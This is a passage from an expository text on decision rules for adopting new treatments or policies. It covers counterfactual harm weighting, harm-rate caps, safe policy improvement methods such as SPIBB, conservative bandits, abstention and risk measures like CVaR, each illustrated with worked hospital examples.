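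The argument has limits. A regulator who believes at least some proposals are good should set a lower bar than this, accepting a few slightly harmful drugs in return for approving good ones more often. Companies may also misjudge their own drugs or have lopsided incentives. In one of Tetenov's examples, a company thinks its drug is probably harmful but runs the trial because it stands to earn ten times as much if the drug turns out to be good, and the regulator loses on average. The rule also deters only those who decide whether to pay for a trial in response to it, so it has no deterrent effect when a hospital's own software compares two drugs using existing records.

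Whatever justifies K, Tetenov's criterion applies it to the average cure rate of a whole population. The hospital would therefore use the same cutoff for both of the imaginary populations described earlier, even though nobody loses a cure from switching in one and a fifth of the patients do in the other.

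## The view that harm to individuals should count separately

People who hold this view might switch drugs in one of those populations and not in the other, because they consider the switch's effect on each patient as well as on the cure rate. Richens and colleagues argue for it with an invented disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it.

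Treatment 1 doesn't help 40% of patients, but half of them recover anyway, so its recovery rate is 60 + 20 = 80%, the same as treatment 2's. The treatments differ when we compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened without treatment. Of 100 patients, 50 would have recovered untreated. Treatment 1 doesn't harm them, and it cures 60% of the other 50, or 30 people. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy to treatment 2 is unrelated to a patient's ability to recover unaided. If so, treatment 2 kills a fifth of the 50 who would have recovered, or 10 people, and cures four fifths of the 50 who would have died, or 40.

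| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with or without it | 50 | 40 |
| Recover only with it | 30 | 40 |
| Recover only without it | 0 | 10 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |
| *Recovery rate* | *80%* | *80%* |

Twenty patients die under each of two treatments. All twenty who die under treatment 1 would have died without treatment, but ten of those who die under treatment 2 would have lived. Richens and colleagues hold that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because they care whether the doctor or the disease caused a death. Since the same number of patients die either way, even someone who cares mainly about recovery rates could accept this preference as a tie-breaker. It is harder to decide how many recoveries to give up to avoid deaths caused by treatment.

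### Splitting an effect into benefit and harm

To answer that, Richens and colleagues measure harm and benefit for each patient against a default, which in this example is no treatment. If a patient ends up with utility u and would have had utility u* under the default, then

benefit = max(0, u − u*),

harm = max(0, u* − u).

Nobody observes u*, so after the fact they average over its possible values. When a patient dies after treatment 2, the chance that the patient would have lived untreated is 10 in 20, so the harm is half a life. A death after treatment 1 involves no harm.

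For every patient, benefit minus harm equals u − u*. If u is the larger number, the benefit is u − u* and the harm is zero. If u* is larger, the benefit is zero and the harm is u* − u, so subtracting it gives u − u* again. Averaging over all patients gives the decomposition theorem:

E[utility of the action] − E[utility of the default] = E[benefit] − E[harm].

The theorem gives 80 − 50 = 30 − 0 for treatment 1 and 80 − 50 = 40 − 10 for treatment 2. In the running trial, the new drug's 4-point advantage is 4 − 0 in Population 1 and 24 − 20 in Population 2. Someone who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between these splits and would accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

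Richens and colleagues change this by subtracting a penalty from the utility U:

V = U − λ × harm.

The default does no harm compared with itself, so an action's expected advantage over it is now

E[benefit] − E[harm] − λ × E[harm] = E[benefit] − (1 + λ) × E[harm].

Harm counts 1 + λ times as much as benefit, so the K used earlier equals 1 + λ. With K = 2, treatment 1 is worth 30 recoveries per 100 patients more than no treatment, and treatment 2 is worth 40 − 2 × 10 = 20 more.

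A simpler fix, which needs no counterfactuals, is to score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, but this works only where treatment 2 is the harmful one. Suppose that in another country the effects are reversed, so that treatment 1 kills 10 people in 100 who would have lived and treatment 2 kills none, while both recovery rates are still 80%. Doctors using the old scores would still choose treatment 1, although it is now the harmful one. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the result. Under mild conditions, there is some change in how actions lead to results after which maximizing that score does needless harm, meaning that another action would have had at least as high an expected utility and done less harm. Retraining on new data doesn't solve the problem.

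Maximizing V never does needless harm in this sense, but the proof relies on the strong assumption that whoever calculates V knows the true causal model. Someone who looked only at recovery rates wouldn't notice if the treatments traded places, because the rates would stay the same.

### The ideal rule

Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the same weighting by assigning a value to treating each of the four kinds of patient instead of leaving them on the default. Here a gained cure adds 1, a lost cure subtracts K, and giving anyone the new drug subtracts c.

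| Kind of patient | The new drug is | Change in utility from switching |
|---|---|---|
| Cured either way | harmless | −c |
| Cured only by the new drug | useful | 1 − c |
| Cured only by the default | harmful | −K − c |
| Cured by neither | useless | −c |

Let b be the share of patients for whom the drug is useful and h the share for whom it is harmful. The average change in utility from switching everyone is b − Kh − c. A trial shows the average effect τ, which equals b − h, so b can be replaced by τ + h. The average change becomes τ − (K − 1)h − c, and the hospital should switch when

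τ ≥ (K − 1) × h + c.

When K = 1, the harm rate h drops out, leaving the symmetric rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the general version the oracle rule because following it requires knowing h. They also allow K to be below 1, for someone who thinks failing to save a patient is worse than harming one. This lowers the threshold for acting.

In the running trial, τ is 4 points if the hospital takes the estimate at face value. With K = 2 and no extra cost, the hospital should switch only if the new drug harms at most 4% of patients. The limit is 8% with K = 1.5 and 2% with K = 3. If the new drug's price and side effects were as bad as losing one cure per hundred patients, the limit for K = 2 would fall to 3%. In Population 1, the hospital should switch at any K, as long as these costs stay below 4 points. In Population 2, it should not switch once K is above 24/20 = 1.2.

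Under Tetenov's criterion, where K applied only to the risk of misjudging the average, such small weights didn't affect the decision. Here a fifth of the patients in Population 2 lose a cure even if the hospital knows both cure rates exactly. A modest K can therefore reverse the decision, and a larger trial won't change that. However, the trial can only put limits on the harm rate.

Even so, the two sides often agree. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, sort patients by whether a treatment helps people like them on average and whether it harms any of them. Both sides would use a treatment that helps on average and harms nobody, and neither would use one that doesn't help on average. They can disagree only about a treatment that helps on average but harms some people. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on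 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, likewise conclude that people who accept counterfactual definitions of harm and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

### Why harm might weigh more

Ben-Michael and colleagues open with a version of the trolley problem. Edward is driving a trolley whose brakes have failed, with five people on the track ahead. He can turn onto a side track, where the trolley will kill one person. If going straight is the default, turning benefits five people and harms one, so under the rule Edward should turn unless K is above 5. Someone who would refuse to turn to save five people but would turn to save fifty has a K between 5 and 50. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill one person to save others has no finite K.

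The maxim "First, do no harm" raises the same issue. Richens and colleagues take it to mean that a doctor's duty not to harm patients comes before the duty to benefit them. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, describe a milder version, in which killing a patient is worse than failing to provide a life-saving treatment. If the duty not to harm always came first, doctors could never give a drug that occasionally kills someone, however many lives it saved. With a finite K, a large enough benefit can outweigh a harm, which is closer to how doctors behave but means the duty is no longer absolute. Sarvet and Stensrud offer an alternative reading that judges harm by averages. They base it on Beauchamp and Childress's standard textbook of medical ethics, in which the duty not to harm also covers imposing risks of harm.

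Wu and colleagues give the real example of the sepsis drug Xigris. In a trial with 1,690 patients, 28-day mortality was 31% in the control group and 6 percentage points lower with the drug, and the US regulator approved it in 2001. A separate analysis found that serious bleeding was 1.5 percentage points more common with Xigris, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011. This example only weakly supports counting individual harm separately. Doctors can observe bleeding as a second outcome, so a hospital could give it a utility, as Manski does for warfarin. Nobody could count the harm that Wu and colleagues want to limit, which here would be deaths among patients who would have lived without Xigris.

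Coercion by the state makes a better case. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release an arrestee, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. An ordinary loss is the same for every detention, whether or not the arrestee would have committed a crime if released. Koch and Imai add a penalty when a more lenient decision would also have led to no crime, so a needless detention counts as worse than one that prevents a crime. They add another penalty for harm to the public, such as when the judge releases someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. The first penalty favours leniency and the second favours restriction, so counting harm separately doesn't always favour leaving people alone.

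However, the bail example doesn't always need a counterfactual loss. A result of Koch and Imai's implies that, if the judge could only release or detain, an ordinary loss could replace the penalty for needless detention. The judge would instead get credit for every release that leads to no crime, which ranks the decisions the same way. With three options, an ordinary loss can't always reproduce the ranking.

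### More deaths in total

As Dawid and Senn object, putting extra weight on harm can mean that fewer people recover. In Population 2, a hospital with K = 2 keeps the old drug, so 5,000 of 10,000 patients recover instead of 5,400. When the outcome is survival, fewer recoveries mean more deaths. Suppose treatment 1 cured only 42% of patients instead of 60%, giving it a recovery rate of 71%. With K = 2, it would be worth 21 recoveries per 100 patients over no treatment, and treatment 2 would still be worth 20. A doctor following the rule would choose treatment 1 and accept nine more deaths per 100 patients to avoid killing ten who would have lived.

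People who hold this view can accept these numbers. In Population 2, switching would take a cure away from 2,000 people and give one to 2,400 others. Someone who thinks taking a cure away is worse than not providing one can consistently refuse to switch, just as someone can refuse to kill one person to save two.

The comparison with killing is weaker when nobody knows who the victims would be. A patient in Population 2 who wants only to recover, and who knows nothing else about their own case, would pick the new drug because it gives them a 54% chance of recovery, compared with 50% for the old one. If the hospital withholds it to protect them from harm, it overrides that choice. An arrestee doesn't choose detention, so the judge can't appeal to consent. The extra weight on harm therefore seems easier to defend when the state uses force than when a patient can accept or refuse a treatment.

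### Capping the harm rate

It may be easier to say that a policy should harm at most 5% of patients than to choose a value for K, since few people could say whether theirs is 2 or 3. Several researchers build the rule around such a cap. In the version by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the hospital seeks the policy that misses the fewest benefits, subject to a cap on the harm rate and, if needed, a limit on how many patients get the treatment. They compare this to a significance test in which harmful treatments are the Type I errors.

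Suppose the hospital in Population 2 could use a blood test to sort its patients into four groups of equal size. The table gives numbers per 100 patients in the whole hospital, 25 of whom are in each group.

| Group | Cured only by the new drug | Cured only by the default | Benefits per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| D | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |
| *All* | *24* | *20* | *1.2* |

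With no cap, a hospital following the symmetric rule gives the new drug to groups A, B and C. This adds 21 − 8 = 13 cures per 100 patients, with a harm rate of 8%. With a cap of 4%, the hospital has to drop group C, which leaves 16 − 4 = 12 extra cures. With a cap of 1%, only group A gets the drug, for 9 extra cures. Halving the harm rate from 8% to 4% reduces the extra cures by one per 100 patients, because harms nearly cancel benefits in group C, which the hospital can drop first. The hospital that couldn't sort its patients could only switch everyone or nobody.

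Capping the total harm rate has the same effect as giving harm extra weight. Wu and colleagues prove that when the cap makes a difference, the best policy treats a group if its benefit rate is more than 1 + β times its harm rate, where β is set so that the total harm rate equals the cap. So 1 + β plays the same role as K, and a tighter cap means a larger K. In the example, the 4% cap gives the same policy as any K between 1.25 and 2.

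However, the weight that a given cap implicitly gives to harms depends on the patients. If all the harm rates in the table were half as high, groups A, B and C together would have a harm rate of exactly 4%. The cap would then exclude nobody whom the symmetric rule treats, so the hospital would in effect be using K = 1. A cap gives harms no extra weight until they reach the limit, so someone who thinks that killing is always worse than letting die should prefer a fixed K.

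The number of cures also depends on what the hospital maximizes under the cap. Wu and colleagues maximize the overall recovery rate, so they would never treat group D, where the drug does more harm than good. A hospital that only tried to miss as few benefits as possible would treat group D too if the cap were 20% and there were enough of the drug, and it would end up with 4 extra cures instead of 13.

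Some researchers would accept a lower recovery rate to reduce harm. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, compare a policy that helps 50% of patients and harms 30% with one that helps 15% and harms nobody. They think the harmless policy clearly fits a no-harm requirement better, although it produces 5 fewer good outcomes per 100 patients. Any K above about 1.17 gives the same ranking.

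They also tested caps on records of 672 children from a study of home visits by specialists. They simulated each child's outcome with and without the visits, so they could count harms that can't be observed in real data. The visits would have harmed 65 of the children, and the cap allowed a policy to harm 13. With no cap and no charge for the visits, the learned policy harmed about 19 children and helped about 177. With the cap, it harmed about 10 and helped about 94, so avoiding 9 harms meant helping roughly 83 fewer children. Some of this loss occurred because the harm rate was unknown. The program had to keep an upper limit on the rate below the cap, so it harmed fewer children than the cap allowed. The limit was calculated by assuming that children who do well without visits are at least as likely as others to do well with them. Without this assumption, the limit was looser and the policy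 had to be more cautious, harming about 6 children and helping about 55.

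## The view that a new choice must first be shown to beat the default

The program that Li and colleagues tested on home visits had no figure for how many children the visits would harm, so it had to allow for a high rate of harm. Many machine-learning researchers want similar caution about average results. In the drug trial example, they would keep the old drug until the data show, at a stated level of confidence, that the new one is no worse.

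Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, write the requirement as

P(value of the new policy ≥ value of the default − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the acceptable chance of failure, often 5%, and the slack ζ is the largest shortfall that doesn't count as a failure. Safe policy improvement means learning a policy that meets this condition.

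The hospital can check the condition with a lower confidence bound. For 95% confidence, it subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate, which gives 54 − 1.645 × 3 = 49.1. This is below 50, so it keeps the old drug. It would switch if it allowed a slack of 1 point, since 49.1 is above 49. It would also switch if it required only 90% confidence, which raises the bound to 50.2, or if a trial four times as large gave the same estimate, which raises the bound to 51.5.

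### A limit on harm instead of a price

With no slack, this check is the one-sided 5% test from Tetenov's table, which corresponds to a K of 102. But K makes each point of loss count more, while δ limits how often losses may happen, and this difference matters when losses vary in size.

A limit on the chance of a loss takes no account of how large the loss is once it exceeds the slack. For example, a 5% limit rules out a drug with a 94% chance of being 10 points better than the default and a 6% chance of being 1 point worse. A hospital that counts losses ten times as heavily as gains (K = 10) would still choose that drug, because 0.94 × 10 − 10 × 0.06 × 1 = 8.8. The same limit allows a drug with a 96% chance of being 1 point better and a 4% chance of being 40 points worse, although even a hospital that counts losses and gains equally (K = 1) would refuse it, because 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 40 =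 −0.64.

People accept this defect because a limit is easy to promise and, like a cap on the harm rate, doesn't require choosing a value for K. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that a manager usually won't let anyone deploy an untested policy without some guarantee about how it compares with the current one. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, add that mistakes can last, because a company may install a policy on many devices it can't quickly update, and in farming or medicine the results may take years to appear.

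### Testing a policy before using it

The hospital has one new drug to test, but a learning program may search through thousands of policies. In reinforcement learning, it looks for a policy that earns high rewards over a whole sequence of decisions, such as the doses in a course of treatment. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, give a way to do this from records of past sequences:

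1. Set aside four fifths of the records for a final test.
2. Use the remaining fifth to find one candidate policy. Among the policies that seem likely to pass the final test, pick the one with the highest predicted value.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from the records set aside.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the default's value. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the default.

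Splitting the records guards against lucky results. If a hospital tested 20 drugs that were all very slightly worse than the default, each at the 5% level, about one would pass by chance. A program that picks and tests its candidate on the same records has the same problem, because it is in effect testing every policy it considers. With the split, the program runs the final test on only one policy, so the chance of a mistake stays at 5%.

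The records come from the old policy, so the program has to reweight them to estimate the new policy's value, using a version of inverse-probability weighting. For each step in a record, it divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios together. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, that record gets a weight of 1,024. Estimates for long sequences therefore vary enormously, and the lower bounds can be very low.

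Thomas and colleagues tried three kinds of bound. One makes no assumption about the shape of the data but is very cautious. When they used it 100,000 times on simulated data with occasional very large values, it never exceeded the true average, although a 5% error rate was allowed. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, need fewer records but can have error rates above 5%. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must get up a hill, the first improvement passed the cautious bound with 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with a better search for candidates. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. Across three test problems, the share of deployed policies that were worse than the default was always below 0.6%.

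A program can also repeat the procedure, using each improved policy to collect the next batch of records. With 200 attempts at Mountain Car, this raised the average score from about 0.6 to between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each round adds another chance of failure. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, where δ is the chance allowed in each round. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. With δ at 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. A hospital that wanted 95% confidence in all 20 rounds together could set δ to 0.25%.

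### Comparing both policies in the same world

A test like this either adopts the whole candidate or keeps the whole default. Petrik and colleagues think this wastes good data, since a program may have plenty for some situations and little for others. They want the program to change the policy where the data are good and keep the default elsewhere.

They start from a set of possible worlds, meaning all the models of how actions lead to results that fit the data reasonably well. A common test requires the new policy's value in its worst world to be at least as high as the default's value in its best world. In one of their examples, there are two possible worlds:

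| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the new policy | 11 | −9 |
| Value of the default | 10 | −10 |
| *Difference* | *1* | *1* |

The common test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better in both worlds. Even the default would fail if we tested it against itself, because −10 is less than 10. The mistake is to compare values from different worlds when only one world can be real. Petrik and colleagues instead look for the policy that maximizes

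min over worlds of [value of the new policy − value of the default],

where both values come from the same world. In the example this is 1, so the program switches.

This matters when the same unknown affects both options. Suppose nobody knows how severe next winter's infections will be, and both drugs cure fewer people in a severe winter. The common test would compare the new drug in a severe winter with the old one in a mild winter, so it could reject the new drug even if it cures more people than the old one in both kinds of winter. In the running trial the two tests agree, because the hospital already knows that the default cures 50%.

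Choosing at random is sometimes best. Suppose one change gains 1 point in the first of two possible worlds and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither is sure to gain anything, but tossing a coin between them gains half a point on average in either world.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their practical version assumes that the effects of the default's own actions are known exactly. This is plausible if the default produced most of the data. The method did well in their tests on customer management and battery trading. Laroche and colleagues object that if the default takes every action at least some of the time, this assumption removes all uncertainty, and the method becomes an ordinary learner with no protection.

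### Copying the default where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues propose a simpler method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The program counts how often each action appears in the records for each state, which here means each kind of patient. If an action appears fewer than N times for a state, the program must choose it in that state exactly as often as the default does. The program gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the best estimate among those with at least N records.

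Here is an invented hospital with three kinds of patient and three treatments, with N set at 30.

| Patients | Treatment | Share under the default | Records | Cured | Share under SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | standard drug | 80% | 800 | 60% | 0% |
| Mild | new drug | 18% | 180 | 65% | 98% |
| Mild | both drugs | 2% | 20 | 75% | 2% |
| Moderate | standard drug | 80% | 320 | 50% | 95% |
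| Moderate | new drug | 15% | 60 | 45% | 0% |
| Moderate | both drugs | 5% | 20 | 70% | 5% |
| Severe | standard drug | 80% | 16 | 25% | 80% |
| Severe | new drug | 15% | 3 | 33% | 15% |
| Severe | both drugs | 5% | 1 | 100% | 5% |

Only 20 patients with mild cases took both drugs, so the share given both stays at 2%. The other 98% get the new drug, which did better than the standard one. For moderate cases, the standard drug did better, so it takes over the new drug's share. Nothing changes for severe cases, because no treatment has 30 records. An ordinary learner would give everyone both drugs, and its choice for severe cases would be based on one patient's recovery.

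Each patient here gets a single treatment. When one decision leads to another, an action's value also depends on what the policy does next, so the program updates its estimates after each revision and repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid, where a program must reach the far corner but moves in the direction it chooses only 75% of the time. The default scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with new data each time. The ordinary learner beat the default on average, but its worst 1% of runs were much worse than the default, sometimes even with very large datasets. The default took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the learner relied on those few results. SPIBB's worst 1% stayed at or above the default, except when N was low and there were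 only ten recorded runs, when it fell slightly below.

SPIBB's advantage depends on having a default worth copying. In another set of experiments, Laroche and colleagues used a poor default that chose almost at random. The ordinary learner did better than SPIBB on small datasets, because nearly any change was an improvement.

A sharp cutoff at N also treats 29 records very differently from 30. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the cutoff with a limit on how much the policy can change in each state. A change in an action's share counts toward the limit in proportion to the uncertainty about that action, so the same change counts half as much for an action with four times as many records. This version found better policies than the original in tests, although Simão and colleagues note that its proven guarantee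 is looser.

All of this requires knowing how often the default takes each action, and few hospitals have written down how often their doctors choose each treatment. Simão and colleagues estimate these shares from the records and prove that a guarantee still holds, though it is somewhat looser and tightens as records accumulate. In their experiments, using the estimates reduced performance only slightly.

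### The data a guarantee takes

The most common complaint about these methods is that they need too much data. If the new drug really cures 54%, a trial with 275 patients will put the 95% bound above 50% only about 38% of the time, so the hospital will probably keep the worse drug. To raise that chance to 80%, it would need about 960 patients on the new drug.

Sequences of decisions need far more. Laroche and colleagues give the number of records that would make an ordinary learner safe:

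N ≥ [8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the highest possible total reward. The discount factor γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. The grid has 25 states and 4 actions, with V = 1 and γ = 0.95. For a slack of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 8.2 million records for each of the 100 state-action pairs.

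SPIBB doesn't need every pair to reach this number, since it copies the default for the others. But its proven slack still depends on N. With N = 20, which worked well on the grid, the slack is about 128, minus the improvement the program predicts. The default and the best policy differ by only 0.2, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at such a low N comes from the simulations, and a hospital has no simulation of its patients that it can run 100,000 times. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) likewise calls the data needed for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large".

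Counting records also fails when hardly any situation occurs twice, as with camera images. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) let a program learn while it acts, but require each new policy to stay close to the previous one. The new probability of an action, divided by the old one, must stay between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action taken 10% of the time can move to anywhere from 8% to 12%. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, the method matched or beat strong existing ones. But it limits change only relative to the previous policy, so small losses at each step could add up to a large loss relative to the original default.

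### Exploring out of a surplus

A hospital that waits for proof before using a drug needs a way to get that proof. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, someone chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learns from each result. A conservative bandit adds a guarantee that the running total never falls below a set share of what the default would have earned. This lets the hospital collect data as it goes while limiting the total loss.

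Suppose the hospital promises to keep its expected number of cures to at least 90% of the default's. After treating 100 patients with the old drug, it expects 50 cures and has promised only 45. It can then give the new drug to 11 patients. Even if none of them recovered, it would still expect 50 cures among 111 patients, just above the 49.95 it promised. Giving the new drug to a twelfth patient could break the promise, so the hospital has to go back to the old drug and build up more surplus. As evidence for the new drug comes in, the hospital no longer has to assume that it might cure nobody, and can try it more often.

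The hospital can learn because it tolerates some loss. If it promised 100% instead of 90%, it would never build up a surplus by using the old drug, and it could never try a drug that might cure nobody. Someone who insists on no expected loss at any time therefore has to rely on data that other people took risks to collect.

### Declining to choose

A program can also decide the clear cases and leave the rest to the default or to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in 1970. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer and c for no answer. If the most likely answer has a probability r of being wrong, the average penalty for giving it is r, so the program should abstain when r is greater than c. With c = 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90% sure. With two possible answers, r is never above one half, so a program with c = 0.5 or more always answers.

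In the running trial, a hospital with no prior opinion would give the new drug a 91% chance of being better. It would recommend the new drug if c were 0.1 and abstain if c were 0.05. Chow's rule treats both kinds of error alike, so the hospital would be equally reluctant to recommend the old drug on weak evidence. The rule favours the default only if abstaining means patients get the default.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to treatment decisions. A policy that abstains for a patient scores the average of the two treatments' outcomes, as if it had chosen by coin toss, plus a small bonus p. If the old drug cures 50% of such patients and the new drug cures 54%, the average is 52 points. Abstaining then scores 55 with a bonus of 3 points, which is better than either drug, but only 53 with a bonus of 1 point, which is worse than the new drug.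 In general, abstaining scores higher than both drugs when their cure rates differ by less than 2p.

The program doesn't need to estimate this difference for each patient. It uses half of the data to find the best-looking policy and every other policy that does nearly as well. It changes each of these other policies to abstain wherever they disagree with the best-looking one. It then uses the other half of the data to pick the changed policy with the highest value, including the bonus. Suppose the best-looking policy gives the new drug to everyone under 60, and a close rival gives it to everyone under 65. They differ only for patients aged 60 to 64, so the changed rival abstains for that group and decides for everyone else.

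Sawarni and colleagues prove that the regret of this method shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(pn), where n is the number of records. Four times as much data therefore cuts the bound to about a quarter, whereas Athey and Wager's bound only halves. Cases where the two treatments are nearly equal slow learning down, and the bonus improves the rate by rewarding the program for abstaining on them. If we remove the bonus and toss a coin whenever the program abstains, the bound returns to the slower rate. The faster rate is therefore valuable only if abstaining is better than guessing, for instance because a specialist takes over.

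To get a policy that is safe to deploy, Sawarni and colleagues replace each abstention with the default. They try several bonuses, from small to large, and test each resulting policy against the default on fresh data. The program deploys the first policy whose lower bound shows an improvement. With five bonuses and an overall error limit of 5%, each test uses the 1% level.

They compared this with two versions of the method by Thomas and colleagues, and with a simpler rule that tests only the best-looking policy. They used simulated data, so they knew which policies were really better. Their method chose a policy worse than the default in at most 5% of runs. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler rule performed best. With 1,000 or more, their method found a real improvement most often and gained the most on average. The program can fall back on a small change when a large one fails the test,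 because larger bonuses make it abstain more and change less. The treatment effect in these simulations followed a simple formula based on two patient characteristics, and real effects may be harder to learn.

### Dangerous defaults and individual patients

A policy can meet the guarantee and still be dangerous if the default was dangerous. SPIBB makes this more likely because it copies the default where data is scarce. Galesloot and colleagues address this by adding a shield, a filter that removes risky actions from the program's options.

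The program first uses the records to estimate a range for the probability of each possible result of each action. It then assumes the least favourable probabilities within those ranges and calculates the chance that an action will lead to an unsafe state before the goal is reached, even if the best actions follow. If this chance reaches a threshold, such as 20%, the shield bans the action. The shield also removes banned actions from the default and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then runs as usual with this corrected default.

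They tested it 1,000 times on each of four problems, including a boat near a waterfall and a maze with two moving ghosts. With little data, shielded SPIBB generally did better than the unshielded version, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the maze, the largest problem, the average of its ten worst runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs, whatever the amount of data. With plenty of data, the two versions did about equally well.

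Unlike the other methods, the shield requires someone to specify which states are unsafe and which results each action could have. In states where no action meets the threshold, the program allows the actions that come closest. The guarantee of improvement is now relative to the corrected default, so a hospital that wanted to know whether its patients would do better than under its old practice would have to check that separately.

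None of these guarantees limits the harm rate. Thomas and colleagues define a policy's performance as its expected return, which is an average, and the other methods use the same definition. With enough data, the new drug would therefore pass as easily in Population 2 as in Population 1.

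## The view that bad outcomes should weigh more whatever caused them

People who hold this view would also treat Populations 1 and 2 alike. They give extra weight to the bad outcomes each choice could bring, regardless of what would have happened under the default, so a death counts the same whether the drug or the disease caused it.

The main worry behind this view is that an average can hide a rare disaster. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) compares two plans. The cautious plan includes protection, and it gains 20 in 99% of cases and loses 110 in the other 1%. The aggressive plan skips the protection, and it gains 40 in 90% of cases and loses 100 in the other 10%. The aggressive plan has the higher average, 26 against 18.7, but a disaster is ten times as likely. Someone who faces this choice every day might accept that risk because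 the gains would cover the losses, but someone who faces it once and couldn't survive a loss of 100 might not.

### Variance, exponential utility and CVaR

The penalty on variance described earlier scores each plan by

mean − β × variance,

where a larger β means more caution. When there are only two possible results, the variance is the probability of one times the probability of the other times the squared gap between them. This gives 0.99 × 0.01 × 130² = 167 for the cautious plan and 0.9 × 0.1 × 140² = 1,764 for the aggressive one.

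Exponential utility gives a result x the utility (1 − e^(−αx))/α, which falls ever more steeply as x gets worse. It is easier to read as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that someone would accept in place of the gamble X:

−(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)].

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in the worst fraction τ of cases. Under the cautious plan, the worst 10% of cases are the 1% that lose 110 and another 9% that gain 20, so their average is (−1.1 + 1.8)/0.1 = 7.

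| Measure | Cautious plan | Aggressive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.7 | 26.0 |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | 17.0 | 8.4 |
| Certainty equivalent, α = 0.02 | 14.1 | −6.7 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 7 | −100 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −110 | −100 |

The second and third rows differ because the results are skewed, and exponential utility penalizes rare large losses more than a variance penalty does. If the results were normally distributed, the rows would match, because the certainty equivalent would be the mean minus α/2 times the variance.

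Variance counts good surprises as risk. A free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9,900. With β = 0.01, its score is 10 − 0.01 × 9,900 = −89, so someone following the rule would refuse it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, note that most practical measures of spread lack monotonicity, the property that would rule this out. The ticket is worth about 0.5 under exponential utility with α = 0.02, and 0 under CVaR over the worst 10%.

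CVaR ignores everything outside the worst fraction of outcomes, so its ranking of plans can depend on which fraction the designer picks. Over the worst 1%, the aggressive plan scores better, at −100 against −110, even though its disaster is ten times as likely.

Supporters of equal weights should find exponential utility the easiest to accept, because it is an ordinary expected utility. With α = 0.02, losing 100 hurts about 7.4 times as much as gaining 100 helps, whatever the starting point. For a stake of 1, the ratio is only 1.02, whereas a loss weight K applies in full to even the smallest loss.

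### From measures to training losses

To train a program on CVaR, engineers can run its policy many times, sort the results and average the worst ones. With 200 results and τ = 5%, the program adjusts its policy to improve the 10 worst, and the other 190 have no effect. Engineers can also use an equivalent formula with a threshold v:

CVaR = max over v of [ v − (1/τ) × E[max(0, v − X)] ].

For the cautious plan with τ = 10%, the best v is 20. The average shortfall below 20 is 0.01 × 130 = 1.3, so the formula gives 20 − 13 = 7, as before. A program can improve v and its policy together in small steps.

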